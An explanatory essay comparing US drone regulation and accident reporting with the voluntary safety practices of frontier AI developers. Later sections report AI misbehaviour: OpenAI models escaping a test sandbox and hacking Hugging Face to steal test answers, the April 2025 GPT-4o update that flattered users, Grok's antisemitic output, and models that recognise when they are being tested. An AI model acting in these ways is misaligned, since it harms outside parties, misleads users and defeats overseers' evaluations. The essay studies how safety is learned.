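| Accident reports | None required by Part 107 | A report could expose an unauthorised flight | Required within 10 days for serious accidents |

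### What the FAA knew about accidents

The FAA proposed Part 107 in February 2015, only five months after the first exemptions, so it had little official experience of commercial flights. AeroSafety World's *First, Do No Harm* (2015) says the proposal reflected lessons from overseeing government drones, whose operators had permission to fly and had filed accident reports. Some of their crews had also used voluntary reporting systems. The Flight Safety Foundation, which publishes the magazine, found that the risks in these records matched those discussed in the proposal.

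One change to the pilot test shows how such a record could help. The NTSB asked the FAA to consider lessons from the April 2006 accident involving a US Customs and Border Protection drone, and suggested several test topics. The FAA added one of them, maintenance and inspection, so commercial pilots had to study it ten years after the accident.

Hobbyists and unauthorised businesses had left no comparable record. The FAA said it had no data suggesting that a risky flight became safer because it was recreational. To decide that flights under Part 107 would not be hazardous, it identified the main dangers and set a limit to deal with each, rather than calculating how likely a drone was to hurt someone. This was a sensible way to begin, and the agency could hardly have done the calculation, which required knowing how many flights people made and how many ended badly.

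Part 107 did little to fill this gap. The FAA first proposed requiring pilots to report any injury and any damage to property other than the drone. After objections, it limited the duty to serious injuries, loss of consciousness, and damage above $500. In a paperwork filing, the FAA said it expected few reports because the operating limits would prevent most accidents.

Several organisations wanted the FAA to collect reports of near misses and control failures too. The airline pilots' union asked for reports of drones that flew away or lost their radio link, so that the agency could measure drones' reliability. An airports' association wanted operators to report whenever they had to evade a manned aircraft. The FAA refused, saying the reports were meant to point its inspectors to accidents that might involve broken rules. As a result, operators had to report a drone that broke a $600 window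 but not one that made a helicopter swerve.

The FAA pointed drone pilots to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential, voluntary scheme for reporting incidents. The agency promises not to use reports against the people who file them, which removes one of the main reasons not to report. Southwest Airlines' pilots asked the FAA to include the scheme in the new test for drone pilots. The FAA declined because it did not test ordinary pilots on the scheme either. But ordinary pilots have instructors who can tell them about it, while Part 107 let drone pilots qualify without one.

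### Whether the 2007 notice cut drone users off from aviation

Some drone practitioners blame the 2007 notice for this distance between drones and the rest of aviation. Egan argues in *Drone NAS Integration, What Really Happened* that the notice made the aviation community keep away from drone users, "and with them went the aviation safety culture". Egan flew commercial drones before 2007 and later held a post in an association of aerial photographers, so Egan knows the subject but also has a stake in the dispute.

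The claim is plausible for commercial operators. Egan recalls that before the notice, the FAA referred people who asked for procedures to the 1981 circular. After the notice, a business that asked for advice risked drawing attention to its forbidden flights.

But some of that distance already existed. AOPA's *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007), published two days after the notice, says the private pilots' association had been pressing the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace. Nor does a strong safety culture emerge from Egan's own description of the earlier period, in which operators could fly at night, out of sight and in the busiest airspace, "or whatever you wanted".

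Some contact with the FAA continued after the notice. Egan's association sent the agency proposed safety guidelines in 2008, and an official advisory committee on small drones delivered its recommendations in 2009. From 2014 the exemptions brought licensed pilots into commercial drone work, so for two years the people flying legally for businesses had more aviation training than the FAA asked of hobbyists.

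The notice left hobbyists free to fly, so if the ban had caused the problem, they should have behaved better than businesses. But an association of agricultural pilots, which wanted stricter rules, told the FAA that model aircraft were responsible for most drone incidents in recent years, including two cases in 2014 in which drones harassed crop-dusting crews. Although hobbyists may simply have flown far more than businesses, this suggests that freedom from the ban was not enough to spread aviation's habits to new flyers. The notice probably made businesses more secretive, but the larger difficulty was that cheap drones attracted many people with no connection to aviation.

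### Permission by default and shared airspace

Critics of the ban made a legal case and a safety case for letting businesses fly drones until the FAA had written a proper rule. Snead bases the legal case on fair warning. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles did not cover an aeroplane, because ordinary people would not understand the words that way. Snead argues that, similarly, few people would think of a small drone as an aircraft.

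Some aviation lawyers made a narrower and more persuasive objection. They accepted that drones were aircraft and that the FAA could regulate them, but said it had to propose a rule and consider public comments before reversing decades of practice. When the FAA finally asked for comments on Part 107, it received more than 4,600 and used some of them to improve the rule. If it had asked in 2007, it could have learned from businesses like SkyPan while they still had little to fear from describing their experience.

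The safety case against the ban is that drones can replace more dangerous flights. SkyPan had taken its photographs from helicopters, which carry people and flammable fuel over crowded streets. When it exempted SkyPan, the FAA accepted that a small drone could be safer for this work. Where the ban kept helicopters in use, it may have increased the risk to the public.

The FAA replies that other people share the airspace and have not agreed to take part in an experiment. After the Pirker decision, the FAA (2014) described its responsibility as protecting people "in the air and on the ground". A drone pilot on the ground may not see an approaching aircraft in time, and a drone that loses its radio link can fly on with nobody in control. These are good reasons to set some limits before a fatal collision happens.

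They do not justify treating paid and unpaid flyers differently. In 2016 the FAA itself said that the purpose of a flight has no bearing on its safety. In 2007 it could have proposed making the main limits in its 1981 circular compulsory for all flyers and requiring them to report close encounters. Such a rule would have dealt with much of the danger to other aircraft and given the agency records of both hobby and business flights. After 2012 the FAA could no longer impose one on hobbyists who met the conditions of section 336.

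## American drones since 2016: identification, accident data and the wait for long-range rules

In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners of hobby drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register, for a five-dollar fee, so that it could identify them. About 760,000 hobbyists did so, according to *That Won’t Fly*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, sued the agency because section 336 barred it from making rules about model aircraft.

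In May 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the registration rule for hobbyists in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*. The FAA had argued that registration served the 2012 act's aim of improving aviation safety. Judge Kavanaugh, quoted in Lawfare, replied that Congress was "always free to repeal or amend" its ban, but that the court had to follow the statute as written.

A list of owners does not record flights or failures, but it lets an agency count aircraft, warn their owners about a hazard and trace a drone that carries its registration number. The FAA had lost even those abilities for hobbyists' drones. Congress restored the registration rule in December 2017, in wording that Rupprecht Law reproduces, and repealed section 336 in October 2018. That section's ban on rules had lasted more than six and a half years, while cheap camera drones became common. The replacement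 law requires hobbyists to pass a short safety test, which the FAA introduced in 2021.

### The collision with an Army helicopter

On 21 September 2017, after the court's ruling but before registration was restored, a hobbyist's DJI Phantom 4 hit an Army Black Hawk near Staten Island, New York. The drone weighed about three pounds. It dented a main rotor blade and left parts lodged in the helicopter, which landed safely.

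The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a drone pilot who had flown 38 times in the previous 30 days but knew little about the rules. On the flight under investigation, he sent the drone 2.5 miles away, out of sight, and followed it on a tablet map. Two temporary restrictions banned drones there, one for a United Nations meeting and one for a presidential visit. He did not know about them and relied on DJI's app to warn him.

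In August, DJI had switched off the app's display of temporary restrictions because a fault was blocking some authorised users, and it had not told its customers. A warning would probably not have reached the pilot anyway, because his tablet had no mobile data connection. The NTSB blamed his decision to fly the drone out of his sight, and listed his incomplete knowledge of regulations and safe practices as a contributing factor.

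The FAA had not required this pilot to take a test. A test might have taught him about temporary restrictions, but it would not have prevented all his violations, because he knew about the 400-foot limit and had still climbed above 547 feet earlier that evening.

The drone's pilot also did not know about the collision until the NTSB contacted him. When the drone failed to return, he assumed it had malfunctioned and fallen into the water, and five days later he bought a newer model. Investigators traced him through the serial number on a motor stuck in the helicopter, because DJI had sold him the drone directly. He had registered with the FAA while the rule was in force, but the investigators had only the motor and part of an arm to work from.

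### Near misses with unidentified drones

If the drone had missed the helicopter by a few feet, investigators would have had no motor to trace. The crew could have reported a near miss, but nobody would have discovered that the drone's pilot did not know about the restrictions or that DJI's app was missing a function. A report of an unidentified drone can have several explanations, and each calls for a different response.

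| What may have happened | Useful response |
|---|---|
| The pilot did not know about a restriction | Training, or better warnings in the app |
| The pilot knew and flew anyway | Penalties |
| The drone lost its radio link and flew on | A change to the drone |
| The object was a bird or a balloon | None |

The FAA collects reports of drone sightings from pilots, police and the public, and publishes them every quarter. It receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, according to the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reports in 2018, the FAA had received more than 6,000 since 2014 but could not verify that most of them involved a small drone, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*. Radar often misses small drones, and pilots struggle to identify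 them.

According to DRONELIFE (2018), officials rarely investigated the reports, and many of the flights may have been lawful. Other organisations that analysed the same reports, including a model flyers' association and a research centre at Bard College, disagreed about how many incidents were significant.

Later figures have similar problems. GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* counts more than 2,000 sightings near airports since 2021, as many as 60 of which led pilots to take evasive action. The FAA's rate of 100 a month would have produced about twice that total by mid-2024, so the two counts probably use different definitions. The count of evasive manoeuvres is more useful, because a pilot who swerves has at least judged the object to be close. But nobody knows how many drone flights took place, so even a reliable rise in close encounters could be due to careless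 flying or to an increase in flights.

### Remote identification

Remote identification (Remote ID) is the FAA's main answer to this problem. Under a rule issued in January 2021, most drones must broadcast an identification number and their position, altitude and speed by a radio signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Drones with built-in equipment also broadcast the pilot's location, while add-on devices broadcast the takeoff location. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but it does not include the owner's name, which the FAA keeps in its registration database.

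Under the court's reading of section 336, the FAA could not have imposed this requirement on hobbyists before Congress repealed the section. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), pilots had until September 2023 to comply, and the FAA said it might not penalise them until March 2024.

Remote ID does less for safety learning than its purpose suggests. The FAA dropped a proposal to also send the data over the internet, so a flight leaves no outside record unless a nearby receiver saved the signal. Hobby drones of 0.55 pounds or less are generally exempt. The signal is also a poor way to warn an approaching aircraft. One researcher told GAO that some devices that meet the FAA's standard have only a fraction of the range of others (GAO, *Transforming Aviation*, 2026).

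Police were slow to benefit too. In early 2024 they had to ask one of 25 FAA agents to match a drone's number to its owner, which typically took up to 48 hours. The updated web page for GAO's *Drones* (2024) reports that by January 2026 the FAA had built a system that let authorised users search its records directly. The Department of Homeland Security had access, but the Department of Justice had chosen not to join.

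Identification does not stop careless flights either. On 9 January 2025, when registration, the hobbyists' test and Remote ID were all in force, a hobbyist's drone tore a hole in the wing of a Canadian firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The aircraft landed safely but was out of service for several days. The drone's pilot had launched it from a parking structure in Santa Monica and lost sight of it after about a mile and a half. He later pleaded guilty to a federal charge. The pilot near Staten Island had made much the same mistake more than seven years earlier.

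Operators with permission to fly can also be careless. In another collision with a helicopter, the NTSB found that a drone operator working for a construction company had exceeded the limits of an authorisation to fly in controlled airspace.

GAO reports that the NTSB opened 37 drone investigations in the United States from 2006 to October 2024, five of them into collisions with manned aircraft. Five cases are too few for statistics, but an investigation can explain a single event far better than thousands of unverified sightings.

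### About 41 accident reports a year

Part 107 requires commercial drone pilots to report serious injuries and damage above $500. The FAA first expected about ten reports a year but received an average of 35, according to its 2020 paperwork filing, *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Accident Reporting*. The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) puts the number at about 41. At 15 minutes per report, reporting takes all U.S. commercial drone pilots combined roughly ten hours a year.

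The FAA forecast that the commercial fleet would pass one million drones by the end of 2025, which would mean about one report a year for every 24,000 drones. Such a low rate may reflect a very good safety record. In 2020 the FAA said that no reported accident had yet caused a serious injury or death, the NTSB's threshold for small drones.

The low number of reported accidents may also reflect pilots who do not report. If each of a million drones made 50 flights a year (an invented figure), there would be one qualifying accident for every 1.2 million flights if pilots reported them all, but one for every 61,000 if they reported one in twenty. The FAA cannot tell these cases apart, because it has no count of commercial flights and no independent count of accidents.

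The reports are also badly suited to finding faults in drones. In 2020 the FAA defended its low threshold as a way to improve its "understanding of UAS [unmanned aircraft systems] reliability". But pilots need not report a drone that loses power and falls into an empty field, because damage to the drone itself does not count toward the threshold. The make and model are optional on the form, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System* (2026), so an analyst could fail to notice that several similar failures involved the same model. Pilots also cannot correct or add to a report after submitting it.

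Outsiders have had trouble seeing the accident reports. In August 2022 Ben Welsh requested them from the FAA under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials first sent him a link to the drone sightings (Welsh, 2022, *Database of sUAS drone accident reports*). After he explained that sightings and accidents were different, the agency eventually released a file. The FAA destroys the records in its reporting system three years after it closes an investigation, although investigated cases can also enter a separate accident database.

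### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

A drone that delivers packages or inspects a long pipeline usually has to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Part 107 allows this only with a waiver, and the applicant must explain, among other things, how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had granted more than 1,000 such waivers.

Most of these operators rely on ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position at least once a second. A drone operator with a receiver can see the aircraft coming and steer away. But gliders, balloons, many crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to broadcast, and hills can block the signal. Some operators add cameras, microphones or ground radar to find aircraft that ADS-B misses.

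A regulator that grants exceptions to a ban can demand data in return. The FAA did this at the test sites Congress ordered in 2012, where operators could try flights that the ordinary rules did not allow. Operators had to send the agency information about their flights, including malfunctions and lost radio links. But in January 2020, GAO reported that the FAA had no plan for analysing the test sites' data and had told the public little about the research.

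A pilot programme for state, local and tribal governments followed in 2017, and its successor, BEYOND, began in 2020 with a focus on long-range flight. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Monthly Flight Reports User Guide* explains the form on which operators reported their flights each month. In January 2021, the FAA added fields for flights under Part 107 waivers. Unlike the accident reports, the monthly reports included the number of flights, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. But the guide lists the population density below the flight as optional, and without it a good record over farmland could be mistaken for evidence that flights over a suburb are safe.

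The FAA's strategy document *Drone Normalization* (2026) credits small early operations with "valuable data" and "crucial insights" that informed the agency's safety protocols. It gives no failure rate and describes no particular failure, so it is hard to say what the FAA learned. The agency's staff may well have learned more than they published, but drone companies outside these programmes could not use unpublished lessons.

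In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the industry's trade association, AUVSI, credits the waivers with enabling innovative uses but complains that they limited growth. The programmes are still expanding. On 27 August 2026 the FAA announced a second phase of BEYOND with up to eight new participants (AirPro News, *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration*, 2026).

### The Part 108 proposal

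In 2024 Congress told the FAA to propose a general rule for long-range flights within four months. The agency missed that deadline by almost a year and published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, by Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025), explains that the rule would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds to fly as high as 400 feet. The rule would also require reporting and record-keeping, according to the FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025).

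The main safety dispute is over who gives way. Under Part 107, a drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a manned aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a long-range drone that does. This would not apply around airports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. An association of hang glider and paraglider pilots had already told the FAA in 2022 that its members could not yield to drones, because drones are hard to see and can fly much faster. The FAA's answer is that these pilots could carry a cheap portable transmitter to keep their right of way, but it has not yet defined the requirements for one.

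In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on the transmitters and the right of way. The following month GAO found that the agency lacked specific steps and milestones for getting drones and other aircraft to communicate with each other. The FAA had granted more than 1,000 waivers without settling the question, probably because most operators relied on other aircraft to broadcast.

The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*) and more than ten years after Part 107 took effect.

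### Rwanda's earlier start

Rwanda allowed routine long-range flights much sooner than the United States did. In October 2016, less than two months after Part 107 took effect, the American company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone. The government was Zipline's customer and the company coordinated its flights with air traffic control, so this was not a case of legal silence.

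Nisingizwe and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022 that drones delivered blood at least 79 minutes faster than road transport, on average, and that the number of units expiring unused fell by 67 percent within a year. A ban like the American one would have delayed these benefits to patients.

Zipline says it has flown more than 100 million miles, in Rwanda and several other countries, without seriously injuring anyone. By the 3/r rule used for self-driving cars, the rate of serious injuries would be below about three per 100 million miles, with 95 percent confidence. If the company's count is complete, this is good evidence that its drones rarely fall on people along the routes they fly.

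Zipline's flight record in Rwanda is much weaker evidence about collisions with other aircraft than about the drone's reliability, because few small private planes fly there. When the FAA let Zipline fly in the United States without observers on the ground in 2023, the company relied on onboard microphones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Millions of miles in quiet skies could not show how well the drone would avoid a plane such as a crop duster.

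### Whether restriction produced better data

American restrictions on long-range flights mainly left operators with less experience. The data were somewhat better, since operators in the FAA's programmes had to count their flights, but the agency published little that other companies could use. The slower start would have been easier to defend if it had produced a detailed public record of lost links, engine failures and evasive manoeuvres.

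Hobbyists' freedom to fly gives little support to the experience hypothesis, however. They had the larger fleet, forecast at 1.87 million drones in 2025, and for years they could fly without training or identification. Their flying produced thousands of sightings that nobody could verify and a few collisions that investigators could explain. The United States therefore had its worst records on the group that flew most, and the flying it recorded best was limited.

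The FAA could have taught the industry more by publishing waiver holders' failures alongside their flight counts. It could have done this without loosening its limits on long-range flights or requiring more flights.

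## Frontier AI models released under voluntary rules

Drone companies needed an FAA waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, but a company could release a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions) without anyone's permission. Negligence and consumer-protection law applied, but no American law set rules for how to test a model or when to release it, so developers wrote their own.

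### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced the language model GPT-2. It feared that people would misuse the full version, so it first released only a small one. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. This *staged release* limited exposure while the risks were least understood, as California's mileage thresholds later did for self-driving cars. But OpenAI chose the stages itself and could have skipped any of them. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse, which was only mildly reassuring, because people who generate spam or propaganda have no reason to tell the developer.

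OpenAI later decided that it had been too cautious. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's view that such an approach treats today's systems with a caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI has now adopted the experience hypothesis as company policy. It favours iterative deployment, releasing a series of increasingly useful systems and learning from each how to make the next one safe. thezvi warns against concluding only that OpenAI looked silly over GPT-2, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

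On 30 November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview". By April 2025, 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Use on this scale far exceeds any laboratory test and, as with Waymo's large fleet, exposes rare faults that a small test would probably miss. Somebody still has to recognise each fault and report it to OpenAI.

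### White House promises and a short-lived federal duty

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. The commitments included promises to report what a system can and cannot do and to let outsiders find and report its vulnerabilities, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024).

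That October, President Biden issued an executive order that made some reporting compulsory. According to Kolt and colleagues, it required developers to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The requirements applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models that learned mainly from genetic sequences. 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 145 days to reach 10^26.

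The order would have given officials test results before an accident, something NHTSA never required carmakers to provide. But it did not require developers to report failures after release or to share information with rivals. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it and before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rules. The order was not in force long enough to show whether the reporting duty improved safety learning.

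By mid-2026 federal officials were intervening case by case. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a government that restricted some models and released others "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The FAA treated commercial drones somewhat similarly before 2016. An AI company that shows officials a dangerous capability may lose a launch, and it cannot look up beforehand what they will accept.

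On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law. The result is close to declared silence. An independent auditor could catch faults that staff had overlooked or excused, but if the findings go no further than the company's own board, rivals will learn nothing from them.

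### System cards, safety frameworks and invited testers

Meanwhile, developers had adopted some testing practices of their own. Many publish a *system card* with a major new model, describing what it can do, how they tested it and which risks remain. *Coordinated Pausing* cites the GPT-4 system card and the Claude 2 model card, both from 2023, which describe early tests for dangerous capabilities. It also cites a survey of 51 experts, in which 98 percent agreed that developers should run such tests and 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

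A *safety framework* is a company's plan for what to do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. The company names a capability threshold, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and tests each model for signs of that capability during development. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards or stop until it has them. Writing the plan early helps because managers find it easier to promise a pause before they have a finished product to sell. But the company also runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the plan.

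In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models broke in to steal the answers to a security test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Some outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved but did not confirm whether it had reached the threshold.

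Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This suggests that company testing is not only for show.

Outside evaluators mostly test models at the developer's invitation. Some developers, for example, promised the British government early access to their models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) objects that companies, or evaluators under contract to test the final product, still do most of the checking of safety claims. Evaluators who depend on a company for access and future contracts have a reason to soften their criticism.

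### How far outsiders can compare disclosures and check promises

System cards are difficult to compare because companies choose their own tests. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 99 percent of blunt requests for dangerous help and 80 percent of disguised ones. A company that tested it only with blunt requests would report 99 percent. Another company that tested an identical model with equal numbers of each kind would report 89.5 percent, and would look worse because its test was harder. California's disengagement counts had the same weakness.

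In 2025 Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on their White House commitments, using only what each had made public. The average score was slightly over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on their commitment to protect model weights. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, since it might protect its weights well without disclosing how, but outsiders cannot tell which is true.

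The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which periodically rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the drop. The index found developers especially secretive about how people use models after release, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate for the models, just as they cannot for Tesla's cars.

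Some promises were specific enough to check. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling very powerful AI and pledged it 20 percent of the company's computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment it had made unilaterally in its scaling policy, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A promise that a company can revise alone gives the public little protection when keeping it becomes expensive, though the company may have good reasons to revise a plan as it learns.

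Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards nevertheless carry some legal force. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped an inexpensive and well-known test could be liable even if its rivals skipped it too. Kierans and colleagues also expect good safety records to reduce a careful company's liability. Company lawyers may still be wary of keeping such records, because Cruise's own messages supplied much of the evidence against it.

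### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure and is one of the fuller accounts a developer has given of its own mistake.

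The cause was how OpenAI trains a model's behaviour. The model writes several replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main signal limiting flattery. In the invented example below, two changes each move a fifth of the total weight from reply quality to user approval.

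| Invented example | Quality | User approval | Score before | Score after one change | Score after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

An engineer who tried either change alone would see the frank reply win comfortably. With both in place, training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem for several reasons. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. The company had no launch test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who liked it. That trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same thing as the faulty training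 signal, so it was unlikely to expose the fault.

Some expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against good metrics and decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Uber's cars had also often encountered jaywalkers, but the company had not designed for them. Both companies had information about the weakness before the failure.

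After the launch, users, AI experts and former executives complained. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour plainly contradicted the company's stated goals. OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after launch, whereas Tesla recalled Autopilot more than seven years after the Williston crash. OpenAI controlled every copy of the model and had a working older version to return to.

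The software developer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's short first public statement "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good post-mortem of a computer outage. In it, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testers, and to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance. It reserved system cards, its main form of disclosure, for big launches, so it had not published one for this change, which reached hundreds of millions of people.

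Other developers that trained on users' ratings could learn from OpenAI's account to check whether their models had begun to flatter users, and to stop relying on user trials that measured approval. They could not repeat the analysis, because OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, the test results or a sample of the conversations. The account is good evidence of how the fault arose but poor evidence of how much damage it did, because OpenAI did not say how many people had received harmful advice.

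The episode partly supports the experience hypothesis. Public use exposed the failure within days, and OpenAI said it also learned how many people sought deeply personal advice from ChatGPT. But a few testers had sensed the flattery before launch, and a test designed to look for it might have caught it then, so it was not a rare fault that only millions of conversations could reveal.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a less instructive case. ABC15 noted that it produced antisemitic and explicit content shortly after product updates. xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts of July 2025, blamed them on a change to the code and instructions around the model, and removed that change. The company gave no comparable account of which tests the change had passed or whether anyone had objected. Rivals could learn to be careful with a chatbot's instructions, but they could learn little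 about why xAI's checks had failed.

### What employees said in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

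The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total soon reached 1,224. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Meta's chief scientist also signed. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the rival laboratories' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

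Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, was more critical of the companies. He accused both of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither company immediately responded, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that he and colleagues did worry about the catastrophe Coxon described, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

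Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models can now recognise when someone is testing them and "will think about the fact". If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, a good result in a system card is weaker evidence of how it will behave in public. Test results for a self-driving car would have the same problem if the car recognised NHTSA's test track and drove better there.

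David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of each error were growing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Iterative deployment relies on learning from failures, which works well while a company can withdraw a bad update in a few days but badly if one failure does irreversible harm.

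OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin.

In its accident investigation, the NTSB could compare what Uber's staff said with video and sensor records, but no independent body has published a similar check of Coxon's or Robinson's testimony. Both knew the companies from the inside, and Coxon gave up equity to leave, which makes him more likely to be sincere but not necessarily right. Insiders' accounts can help an investigator decide where to look, but they seldom include enough detail for a rival's engineers to know what to fix. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing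 their concerns, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they described few specific failures.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Departures may put pressure on managers and free people to speak. But the companies also lose the employees most likely to notice a fault and argue for a delay, such as the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update. Whether leaving helps depends partly on whether managers had been listening to these employees.

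### What volunteer incident databases capture

There was no federal duty to report failures, so volunteers began collecting them. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found two databases that tried to cover AI harms of every kind. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, and by September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. The other, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. Members of the public send in news articles, and editors check and classify them.

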